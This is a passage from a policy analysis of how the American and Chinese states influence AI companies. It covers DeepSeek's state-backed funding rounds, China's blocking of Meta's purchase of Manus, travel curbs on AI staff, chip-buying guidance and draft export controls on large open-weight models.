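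The essay also describes a new kind of "capture", in which the state takes over companies whose technology has become critical. The exports programme doesn't fit that description well. Public money and diplomatic help go to companies that asked for them, and officials gain little say over what the companies make. This fits the company-influence reading better. Officials' main power is choosing among applicants, which matters because a group without public finance may lose a sale to one that has it.

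Press reports in November 2026 described a plan to go further and name more than two dozen companies as national champions. A list that long could include most of the large American chip, cloud and model companies, so the label would probably give none of them much advantage over the others. The label would matter more to a smaller company left off the list, whose foreign customers might wonder why Washington had not chosen it. If the label works like the exports programme, champions would gain support from American embassies and cheaper finance for their customers.

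The label could also hurt the companies. A champion that relies on embassies to win contracts has more to lose from a public dispute with the White House. It may also find it harder to persuade foreign customers that it would keep serving them if their government had a dispute with the United States. Intel warned its shareholders of a similar risk to foreign sales when the government became one of its owners.

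## How does the Chinese state steer its AI companies?

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and officials have since gained many ways to influence what companies build. This makes control harder to observe in China than in the United States, because a Chinese lab that chooses a product to please officials may leave no record that it wanted to build something else. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, by contrast, the company publicly refused and sued.

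### Plans, permits and purchases

A national plan sets goals, and ministries, cities and state-owned companies pursue them through funding and rules. According to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), the idea behind the 2017 plan was that Beijing would direct capital, mobilise companies and recruit talent. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 tells party bodies to take "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology. It also promotes "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into industry, public services, government and science. According to Triolo, the plan provides for government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, national monitoring and allocation of that power, and model evaluations. These are mostly tools for influencing labs, and they don't specify which model a lab should build.

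Shanghai has its own version of AI Plus. STCSM, the city's science and technology commission, lists local measures on AI applications, manufacturing, robots and open-source software. The city is also introducing a common system for identifying computing resources and connecting the platforms that allocate them. If the system shows where there are spare processors, the city can offer them to the companies it wants to help.

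Public-facing AI services must register before launch. STCSM counts 137 registered large models in Shanghai, about a fifth of the national total at the end of 2025 if both counts use the same definition. Registration lets officials delay or refuse a product before it has any customers. The hundreds of approvals suggest that officials are not using this power to reserve the market for a few favoured companies, but the figures do not show how many services failed or what developers removed to pass.

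Golden shares and party cells give the state a presence inside companies. A golden share can carry a veto over content, like the one the *People's Daily* acquired. If the state holds such a share in the unit that runs one of a large platform's services, the veto can cover what users see without affecting the parent company's other businesses. Such a veto would reach further into an AI company than into a video site, because everything a chatbot writes is content. Party cells are less formal, but they let officials learn about decisions and make their views known without issuing an order.

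State-owned companies buy from AI companies, supply them and invest in them. SASAC, the agency that oversees the central government's companies, is pushing them to invest more in computing, support AI Plus projects and collaborate on open-source software, according to Triolo. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that telephone operators can connect a lab with cloud services and business customers. A lab that offends China Mobile could therefore lose sales as well as an investor.

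The state can steer a company without giving it orders by offering it cheap computing. In an invented example, a city rents a start-up 1,000 processors for 4 million yuan a month, half the market price, in a data centre that uses Huawei chips. The start-up rewrites its software to run on them. After a year it has saved 48 million yuan, but switching back to Nvidia chips would mean paying the full price and rewriting the software again. Discounts from private cloud companies have the same effect. Zhang reports that Alibaba made some of its investments in AI labs partly in cloud credits, which tied the labs to its data centres.

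Triolo compares these arrangements to an exoskeleton that the state builds around private companies instead of absorbing them. A company can usually decline a subsidy, a contract or a cheap data centre, but it can't decline registration. The control the state gains from subsidies, contracts and data centres depends on how badly the company needs them.

### Did the state buy into DeepSeek?

The central government launched the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The money came from the third phase of its semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, which invests in Chinese chipmakers. In March 2025 officials also announced a broader venture capital fund for advanced technology, which they expected to bring in $138 billion, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. Cities also have their own funds. TechNode's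 *Shenzhen establishes RMB 1.55 billion artificial intelligence and robotics industry fund* (2025) describes one backed by a city investment company.

DeepSeek was the national fund's most prominent investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for its research through his hedge fund and refused outside money for years. He accepted it in 2026 to buy more computing capacity and improve employees' benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan invested, as Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, though many observers had expected the Big Fund to lead the investment.

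DeepSeek's second funding round closed in June. DeepSeek never announced it, but a luggage maker that had invested through another fund told the stock exchange in July that the investment was complete. The national AI fund contributed only about 980 million yuan, according to 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The luggage maker's filing implies that DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan, so the state fund's money would have bought about 0.28 percent of the company.

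The state fund reportedly got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes and can't sell for five years. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the state fund invested directly in DeepSeek, has votes and can sell at any time. These details come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify them.

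The state fund's 0.28 percent holding in DeepSeek can't block any decision unless the fund also has special rights like those of a golden share. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority under Chinese company law, so a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block one, according to DIGITIMES. Liang raised his direct holding from 1 to 34 percent in April, just enough for that veto, and he controlled about 84 percent in all before the outside money arrived. A newsletter, CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, concluded that companies dealing with DeepSeek are now in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing, which overstates what the fund's votes can do by themselves. CIW refers to the fund's "seat", but the rights it describes are votes and the freedom to sell, not a place on the board or a veto.

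DeepSeek raised far more in a second round that autumn.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Founder's own contribution | About 20 billion yuan | None reported |
| Share of the money from state-backed investors | 2 percent | 27 percent |
| Votes for those investors | Yes, for the national AI fund | No |

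The percentages come from an investor breakdown by The Information, which 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光* summarises. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion yuan, about eight times what the national AI fund had invested, but like everyone else in the round they got no votes. State-backed investors hold 27 percent of the partnership that holds the new investors' money. The partnership owns about 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so their share comes to less than 5 percent of the company. Liang's combined holding fell to about 67 percent, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, and he also manages the partnership.

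State investment may have risen suddenly because Beijing wanted a larger role in its most famous AI company, or because state-owned companies wanted shares in a business whose valuation had risen by more than half in a few months. Investors seeking control would normally ask for voting rights, but these state-backed investors accepted terms that gave them none.

### What does a small stake achieve?

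Zhang argues that the fund invests as large technology companies do, to strengthen an ecosystem, and that its money helps align a company's products with national aims. DeepSeek's open-weight models have users all over the world. If they run well on Huawei's Ascend processors, more developers will learn to use Huawei's software and more customers will buy Chinese chips. On Zhang's account, the state benefits even if the fund never votes against Liang.

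Zhang contrasts this with American proposals for public stakes in AI labs, which are mainly meant to share the profits with citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. Zhang warns that such stakes could make the labs too big to fail. She recalls the controversy in 2025 when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's computing costs.

Zhang's worry that a government will hesitate to act against a company it partly owns should apply to China too. State-backed investors put about 29 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, and the officials responsible for that money would lose if the internet regulator took DeepSeek's chatbot offline. Zhang also compares American proposals with an existing Chinese fund. Washington's actual stakes do not fit her contrast well, since officials used the golden share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant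 running.

DeepSeek was working with Huawei before the state fund invested, which weakens the idea that the stake produced the alignment. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, after giving early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to 陳, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*. The fund invested about seven weeks later. By then, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are far too large for a billion-yuan investment to matter, had together ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's AI chips. Zhang acknowledges that DeepSeek was already moving in this direction, and Liang may have expected official goodwill to follow. But any lab that could lose access to Nvidia's chips at short notice has a business reason to prepare for Huawei's.

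Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Chinese labs have concentrated on cheap, efficient models, which a company short of chips would build anyway and which the government also wants for its AI Plus initiative. These models therefore don't show whether the chip shortage or government policy mattered. Stronger evidence of state steering would be Chinese labs optimising their models for Huawei's chips even when they could freely buy Nvidia's best.

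The stake probably matters least as a source of money. Liang's own contribution was about twenty times the fund's, and DeepSeek had to turn investors away a few months later. The fund may have had more influence by showing banks and local officials that Beijing approved of the company. The money would matter much more to a smaller lab that cannot find other investors.

### Price wars and rival provinces

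Lin argues that market forces drive China's rise in AI as much as state direction does. Chinese commentators use the word "involution" (*neijuan*) for competition so intense that it wears everyone down, and Lin finds it in prices, hiring and local government.

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99 percent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and many mid-sized developers lost their margins. In May 2026 DeepSeek made permanent a 75 percent price cut on its V4-Pro model. When it had released the V4 preview in April, shares of its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax each fell about 9 percent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that both fell again after DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September. Some in the industry now speak of a "DeepSeek death zone" for companies that can neither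 outperform DeepSeek nor undercut it.

Lin cites a 2024 report that nearly 80,000 Chinese AI companies had stopped operating, and an official count of 5,100 AI companies a year later. The two counts can't cover the same kinds of company, and the larger one presumably includes many businesses that did little more than register as AI companies. Together they still suggest that the state lets most AI companies fail.

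But price wars are weak evidence that companies are free of the state, because cheap models also help AI Plus by encouraging factories and offices to use them. Competition for staff is better evidence. According to CIW, DeepSeek lost Guo Daya to ByteDance, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, and Luo Fuli, who had worked on its V3 model, to Xiaomi. If the government had wanted DeepSeek to be its one champion, it would have had reason to stop these researchers from joining domestic rivals. It evidently didn't stop them, and Liang had to offer better pay.

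State bodies have also invested in several of the competing companies. WireScreen (2026), which analyses corporate records, found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, all indirectly, through funds and partnerships. Their stakes range from 7.4 percent for the national pension fund to 0.1 percent for a district asset office. Yicai Global (2026) reports that the Beijing AI Industry Fund and China Mobile joined Moonshot's investors in May. But the venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company, led that round, and Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year, according to China Daily. The pension fund probably wants a return, while a district office may want jobs and tax revenue. The combined 18.1 percent would amount to a single controlling interest only if someone coordinated the 18 bodies.

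Provincial governments often don't coordinate their support for AI companies. Lin reports that more than 30 of them are backing their own preferred companies, sometimes in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions, rather than national security or Beijing's directives. Investment is also poorly coordinated, according to Yuan (2025) in *Venture capital and its role in facilitating better development*, because state and private investors don't divide the work sensibly, and money rushes into fashionable areas of AI and then leaves all at once.

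This rivalry is evidence against central control but not against state control, since provincial governments are part of the state. A start-up that ignores Beijing's priorities may instead have to follow those of the city that owns its data centre. But a company that several provinces want can bargain with each of them and move to the one that offers the best terms. That gives the strongest companies some influence over local officials, much as American companies have when states compete for a new factory.

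### What protects a private company?

Chinese officials promise to support both the public and the private economy, a policy they call the "two unwavering principles". Triolo notes that the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of China's economy. He reads the law, along with official promises on pay, staff mobility and access to computing, as a sign that Beijing knows it can't produce leading AI by command.

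The law did not stop officials from discouraging Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200, even though choosing a supplier is an ordinary business decision. Informal advice is hard to challenge in court under any law, because officials need not put it in writing. The law may help private companies more in disputes with local officials over contracts or unpaid bills, where there is written evidence.

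DeepSeek's founder, Liang, kept control of his company, a result the law's supporters would want. But he protected himself with a large shareholding, a partnership he manages and more willing investors than he could accept. A founder in a weaker position could not have demanded the same terms. It would be stronger evidence of legal protection if a private company used the law to overturn an official decision and then kept its licences and contracts.

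### Does steering make seizure unnecessary?

Triolo's case against seizure is that the state already has most of what ownership would give it and that a takeover could ruin the lab. The departures of researchers from DeepSeek support the second point. If engineers will move to Tencent or ByteDance for better pay, they would probably also leave a state-run lab, leaving the state with the computers and an older model. Officials could ban engineers from leaving but could not easily make them do good research.

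The first half is harder to test, because a lack of seizures could have other explanations. Officials may not want much from the labs, or the labs may already share their goals. To show that steering works, one has to find companies that resisted it.

DeepSeek has come closest to resisting, though only in small ways. It vetted its new investors, and sources told 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, that it left them almost no room to negotiate. One state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not let it join the partnership structure, and DeepSeek evidently did not change the structure to accommodate it. DeepSeek was therefore able to set terms even for a state-owned investor, but this was one investor among dozens, and its absence did not hurt DeepSeek.

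In a second episode, a transcript of remarks widely attributed to Liang spread online in July 2026. The remarks mentioned China's persistent lag behind the United States and reliance on Nvidia's chips, both awkward points for a government that promotes technological self-reliance. DeepSeek then told investors that it was suspending its second funding round, partly because the reports frustrated Liang, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript was genuine. By early August the company had resumed the round, and Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* reported that DeepSeek and its investors hoped to proceed quietly.

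No public penalty followed Liang's reported remarks, and state-backed investors committed far more money than before. Regulators had halted Ant Group's share sale after Jack Ma attacked officials in a public speech, but Liang's remarks were private and described a weakness that the government openly tries to fix. The state may also need DeepSeek more than it needed Ant.

Liang has also told investors that DeepSeek will put research before commercial products and has no interest in anything that doesn't make its models more intelligent, Jiang and Chen report. AI Plus emphasizes putting AI to work in the economy, but the state invested in DeepSeek anyway. It can tolerate the company's priorities because it can leave deployment to other companies, which can use DeepSeek's open models for free.

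In the H200 case, the state's position conflicted directly with companies' commercial interests, and the state prevailed. Companies that wanted the chips mostly went without them for months, which hurt their businesses. Nvidia's later licensed sales to China suggest that officials relaxed their position somewhat. It is unclear whether the companies' complaints persuaded them or domestic chips ran short.

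Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- An indispensable lab resists guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American labs reach a dangerous level of capability while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
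- The state loses control of computing, for example because labs rely on foreign data centres.

Even then he expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access or direct instructions before any formal takeover.

The last condition has already been met to some extent, if reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia are right. Beijing did not seize either company, which fits his prediction. But he counts only foreign arrangements that Beijing finds "strategically unacceptable", and outsiders usually learn which ones those are from Beijing's actions. If any outcome short of seizure shows that steering was enough, only a seizure could count against his view.

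The military condition would be a better test, but no Chinese lab is known to have refused military terms as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, while American labs supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. American officials would dispute this comparison, since the Pentagon lists Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as alleged Chinese military companies. Chinese military contracts are also much harder for outsiders to see, so the lack of a known refusal could mean that no lab has received such a demand, or that a lab agreed to one without the public knowing.

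DeepSeek may soon provide better evidence about ownership. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology exchange, and aims to file its prospectus by the end of 2026. The prospectus should show which shareholders have special rights. If the national AI fund can veto DeepSeek's products or choice of directors, the fund's 0.28 percent stake will look much more like a golden share than a small investment.

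## Can Chinese AI companies, their staff and their computing leave the state's reach?

A Chinese lab that stays in China and does what officials want may be obeying them or simply agreeing with them. A company that tries to leave probably sees staying as a burden, so how officials respond is better evidence of state control than a party cell or a golden share. A company can move its ownership, staff, computing and models abroad separately, and the United States restricts the departure of all four in some form.

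### Selling the company

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces its history. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect, founded in April 2022, developed the early version. A related company in Singapore released Manus in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark. By the summer it had moved its headquarters and most of its staff out of China. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the purchase price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

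Five people with knowledge of the sale told Reuters that neither Meta nor Manus had asked Beijing to approve it or Manus's earlier move to Singapore, according to The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*. In January the commerce ministry announced that it would check the deal against rules on export controls, data transfers and investment. On 27 April another body, the foreign investment security review office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement gave no reasons, and *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes it as a one-line statement.

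The office was applying review rules that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a foreign investor must file before taking control of a Chinese business in fields such as key technologies or internet services. Influence over a company's staff or technology can count as control, even without a majority of its shares. Officials review the deal in three stages of up to 15, 30 and 60 business days, and can extend the last. They can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.

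It was less obvious why these rules covered an American company buying a Singaporean one. The Chambers article points to the Foreign Investment Law, which covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". It also notes that the decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than to any company's shares, which let officials treat the Beijing research, the move and the sale as a single matter.

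Accounts conflict over how much of the project was still in China. Manus reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. But IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. If so, the Chinese government reviewed the foreign purchase of a business on its territory, as many governments would. If Manus's figures are right, the government claimed a say over a company mainly because its product had once been Chinese. The state-backed newspaper Global Times defended the broader claim, arguing that where Manus was incorporated mattered less than its links to China in technology, talent and data.

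China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus worked faster than some expected. In April a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that undoing a completed deal was hard and that the order was mostly a warning, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again and that some users might lose data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). China probably had leverage beyond its review rules, since Manus's two co-founders were reportedly in China and unable to leave, and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China.

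Takeover review by CFIUS is the nearest American equivalent, and it has reached just as far. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to undo its 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a video app run from Shanghai that had many American users. Both companies were Chinese, and the deal had already closed. American presidents don't give detailed reasons for such orders either.

The two systems differ more in what a company can do after a decision against it. ByteDance sued, and it kept control of TikTok's American business for more than five years. Under Chinese law, a company can't appeal a security review decision to a court or another agency. The Chambers article argues that companies' real opportunity comes earlier, during the review, when they can consult officials, answer questions and change their plans. It infers that the ban probably followed failed talks, but the decision doesn't disclose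 whether any took place.

Rivalry with the United States explains part of the ban. Zhou thinks officials were worried about data, the loss of technology, a restructuring that looked like evasion, and strengthening an American competitor. The first three worries would have applied to a non-American buyer too. Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that Beijing had made clear that Chinese AI was "not for sale to American companies, full stop", but no comparable bid from another country has tested whether the buyer's nationality matters. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, argued that the ban did not stop AI companies from going abroad.

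Zhou believes this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 rules. As with CFIUS, the number of formal bans doesn't show how many buyers quietly abandoned deals.

### Raising money abroad

Beijing has reportedly told the AI developers Moonshot AI, ByteDance and StepFun that they need government approval before accepting American investment. IBTimes UK reports this second-hand, and without a published text, outsiders can't check which companies the instruction covers or what officials would approve.

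The published rules concern technology more than money. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued provisions on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, Article 13 applies the technology-export rules to transfers made as part of an investment abroad. A start-up that put its code into a new Singapore subsidiary could therefore need permission even without a foreign buyer.

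Officials are also making it harder to list abroad. Many Chinese technology companies use a "red chip" structure, in which an offshore holding company owns the Chinese business and lists in Hong Kong. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reported in May that the securities regulator was treating these structures more strictly. That pushes companies towards listing a Chinese parent company, which Chinese regulators can supervise more easily.

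Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have also barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. For AI, one trigger is developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so the rules already keep most new American venture capital out of the labs that trained them. Beijing's approval requirement affects those labs less than it seems to, because Washington would have blocked most of the money that Beijing restricts.

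However, the American rules exempt shares traded on a stock exchange, so an American fund that can't join a private round may still buy a lab's shares in Hong Kong. This makes Chinese limits on listings more important than they look. The American rules also set published thresholds, so investors can work out in advance what the Treasury forbids. They have to ask what Beijing will allow, because the reported Chinese instruction names recipients.

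### Letting people travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed permission to go abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which notes that China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Extending the practice to private firms was new. Officials reportedly chose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not only by their rank or employer.

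| Restriction | Form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid visiting the United States, 2025 | Informal | Press report |
| Duty to report foreign trips beforehand, for some engineers | Informal | Unnamed sources, one news agency |
| Approval for foreign trips, from early 2026 | Individual notice | Unnamed sources, one news agency |
| Approval for spouses and children, autumn 2026 | Individual notice | Same agency |
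| Manus's co-founders barred from leaving, March 2026 | Order to two people | Unnamed sources, two news organisations |
| Exit bans for endangering "industrial or technological security", from 15 September 2026 | Published State Council rules | Official text |

The reports of the travel approval requirement are detailed and consistent, but both come from Bloomberg and may share sources, so the second adds less than an independent report would. According to the later report, published in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), relatives of certain executives need approval even for short trips. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. The best-documented individual case is that of Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the founders of Manus. Reuters and the Financial Times each reported that the authorities had barred them from leaving China,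 and Reuters added that regulators had first summoned them to Beijing for talks.

The September rules are a separate measure with a clearer legal basis. Citizens who break the regulations on importing and exporting technology can lose the right to leave China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who did something illegal abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that officials can define the offences vaguely and change them easily, and that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only when they see actual cases. A founder planning to sell a company could reasonably worry that an unlicensed technology transfer would stop him from leaving China as well as end the sale.

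American restrictions on AI staff are narrower. People with security clearances have to report foreign travel, and some need approval for it, but they accept this when they apply for the clearance, which they can give up. Since October 2022, American citizens have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, which forced engineers working in China to choose between keeping their jobs and complying with American law. The rule limits their work abroad but not their travel. During the Cold War the State Department did refuse passports to suspected communists, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Congress had not given it that power.

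If Bloomberg's account is accurate, the approval requirement is stronger evidence of state control than any other limit on leaving. It has no published criteria and restricts people who never agreed to secrecy. It may also backfire, because it gives ambitious engineers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

### Buying chips at home and renting them abroad

Chinese officials have influenced chip purchases mostly through meetings and unpublished advice. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. That September, the Financial Times reported, the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a processor Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. When Washington then allowed H200 sales, Chinese officials discouraged those purchases too.

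The companies had wanted the chips, as Alibaba's request for about 950,000 suggests. Those that followed the advice had to train on weaker hardware, ration what they had or pay to rent elsewhere. Chinese chipmakers gained, and their share of the home market for AI processors had reached 41 percent by May 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American restrictions also contributed by keeping Nvidia's best products out.

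*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* cites a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has made getting around foreign controls on AI technology a national priority. If the report is right, the state discourages purchases of American chips that Washington licenses while encouraging those that Washington forbids. These policies are consistent if officials mainly worry about dependence, because Washington can stop granting licences at any time.

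The United States also tells companies not to buy a rival's technology. A 2018 law forbids federal agencies to contract with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Washington has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Companies can read the published texts of these measures and sometimes challenge them in court, but a Chinese lab that gets an official's advice in a meeting has no published text to challenge.

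Chinese companies have most clearly acted independently in their use of computing abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia, and the White House has accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand to build Kimi K3. The Chinese government rejects the accusation, and Moonshot has not responded to it.

Renting computing abroad probably doesn't take a company out of Beijing's reach. The data centre may be in Malaysia, but the company's headquarters and staff are in China, where officials can summon its managers and engineers. Renting abroad mainly helps companies escape American control and gives China better models, so officials have had little reason to object. ByteDance's use of foreign data centres therefore isn't evidence that it can defy the state.

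The company would face more resistance if Beijing wanted the computing to move home. A draft export rule from October 2026 moves somewhat in that direction by treating the deployment of certain powerful models on foreign servers as a technology export. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Chinese provider that owns the foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence. A provider that rents them might need a fuller review, and the American remote-access rule of November may already stop the servers' owner from buying enough chips. American companies need permission to build abroad too. Microsoft had to get export licences to send Nvidia chips to its data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

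### Publishing the model

Open-weight models leave a country more completely than anything else a lab produces, because nobody can recall the copies. Beijing has still let Chinese labs release their best models this way. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials could have stopped these releases and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

He says free release brings a start-up attention, which helps it attract investors and engineers. It also helps a lab that has too few chips to serve millions of users while training its next model, because others can run the released model on their own machines. The state gets Chinese technology into workflows around the world, some goodwill, perhaps customers for Chinese cloud services, and cheap competition for the American labs that charge high prices. Since both sides benefit, the releases are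 about equally consistent with state control, light regulation and company influence.

Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models once they could help dissidents organise. Webster thinks this is unlikely, because running the most capable models can take millions of dollars of hardware and reaching a large Chinese audience means using platforms that verify users' identities. He takes the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. That danger hadn't changed policy by August, perhaps because Chinese models were still well behind the leading American ones at hacking.

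Officials were already considering limits by then. In July Reuters reported that they had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese technology.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export controls. For large models the draft covers the weights, source code and training methods, among other things. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, sets out three thresholds, any of which would be enough:

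- Training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on performance, use, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, but four have reached the second, including Kimi K3. The difference comes from mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an invented figure, training would have taken 6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. With all the parameters active, it would have taken about 5.8 × 10²⁶.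 A limit on operations alone would therefore miss very large Chinese models that a limit on parameters would catch.

The first two thresholds are as clear as any in American law. The third is less clear, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and a model could qualify by placing tenth in one specialised test. Press accounts differ on whether the thresholds apply to every model or only to models trained on "important data". Chinese regulators define that term broadly, as data whose leak could harm security, the economy or public safety. If the thresholds apply only to models trained on important data, a lab could avoid the controls by leaving such data out of its training.

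The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). These aims don't fully explain the list, which also covers solar panel technology, where China plainly wants to keep an industrial lead. The United States has similarly justified chip controls by citing both military danger and its technological edge.

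The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would stay unrestricted. Exports involving open-source models would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. The companies may have talked officials out of stricter limits, or officials may never have intended them. By contrast, Washington's June order against Anthropic cut off even online use, and it came in a letter to one company instead of a published draft. The Chinese ministries took comments on their draft until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

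One part of the measure took effect on 16 October, without waiting for comments. Since then, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list. The requirement covers licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreigner. If the draft becomes final, a sale like that of Manus would need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

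On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days is quick, which suggests that registration was mostly a way of collecting information. But the announcement also reassured foreign customers, and officials may have hurried the two famous companies through to achieve that.

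None of DeepSeek's models has more than 2 trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects the next ones to cross that threshold. If the state licensed such a model automatically, Liang, DeepSeek's founder, would still decide whether to publish it. A delay, or a request to hold back the weights, would put the state in conflict with Liang, who has built the company's reputation on giving its models away.

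## Do the companies follow the governments, or the governments the companies?

AI executives have often been talking to officials for months before those officials make a decision about their company. According to the view that companies influence governments, those talks explain the decision better than rivalry with China does. In this view, executives describe a race, officials repeat the description, and the executives get the policy they wanted.

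### The race as an argument against rules

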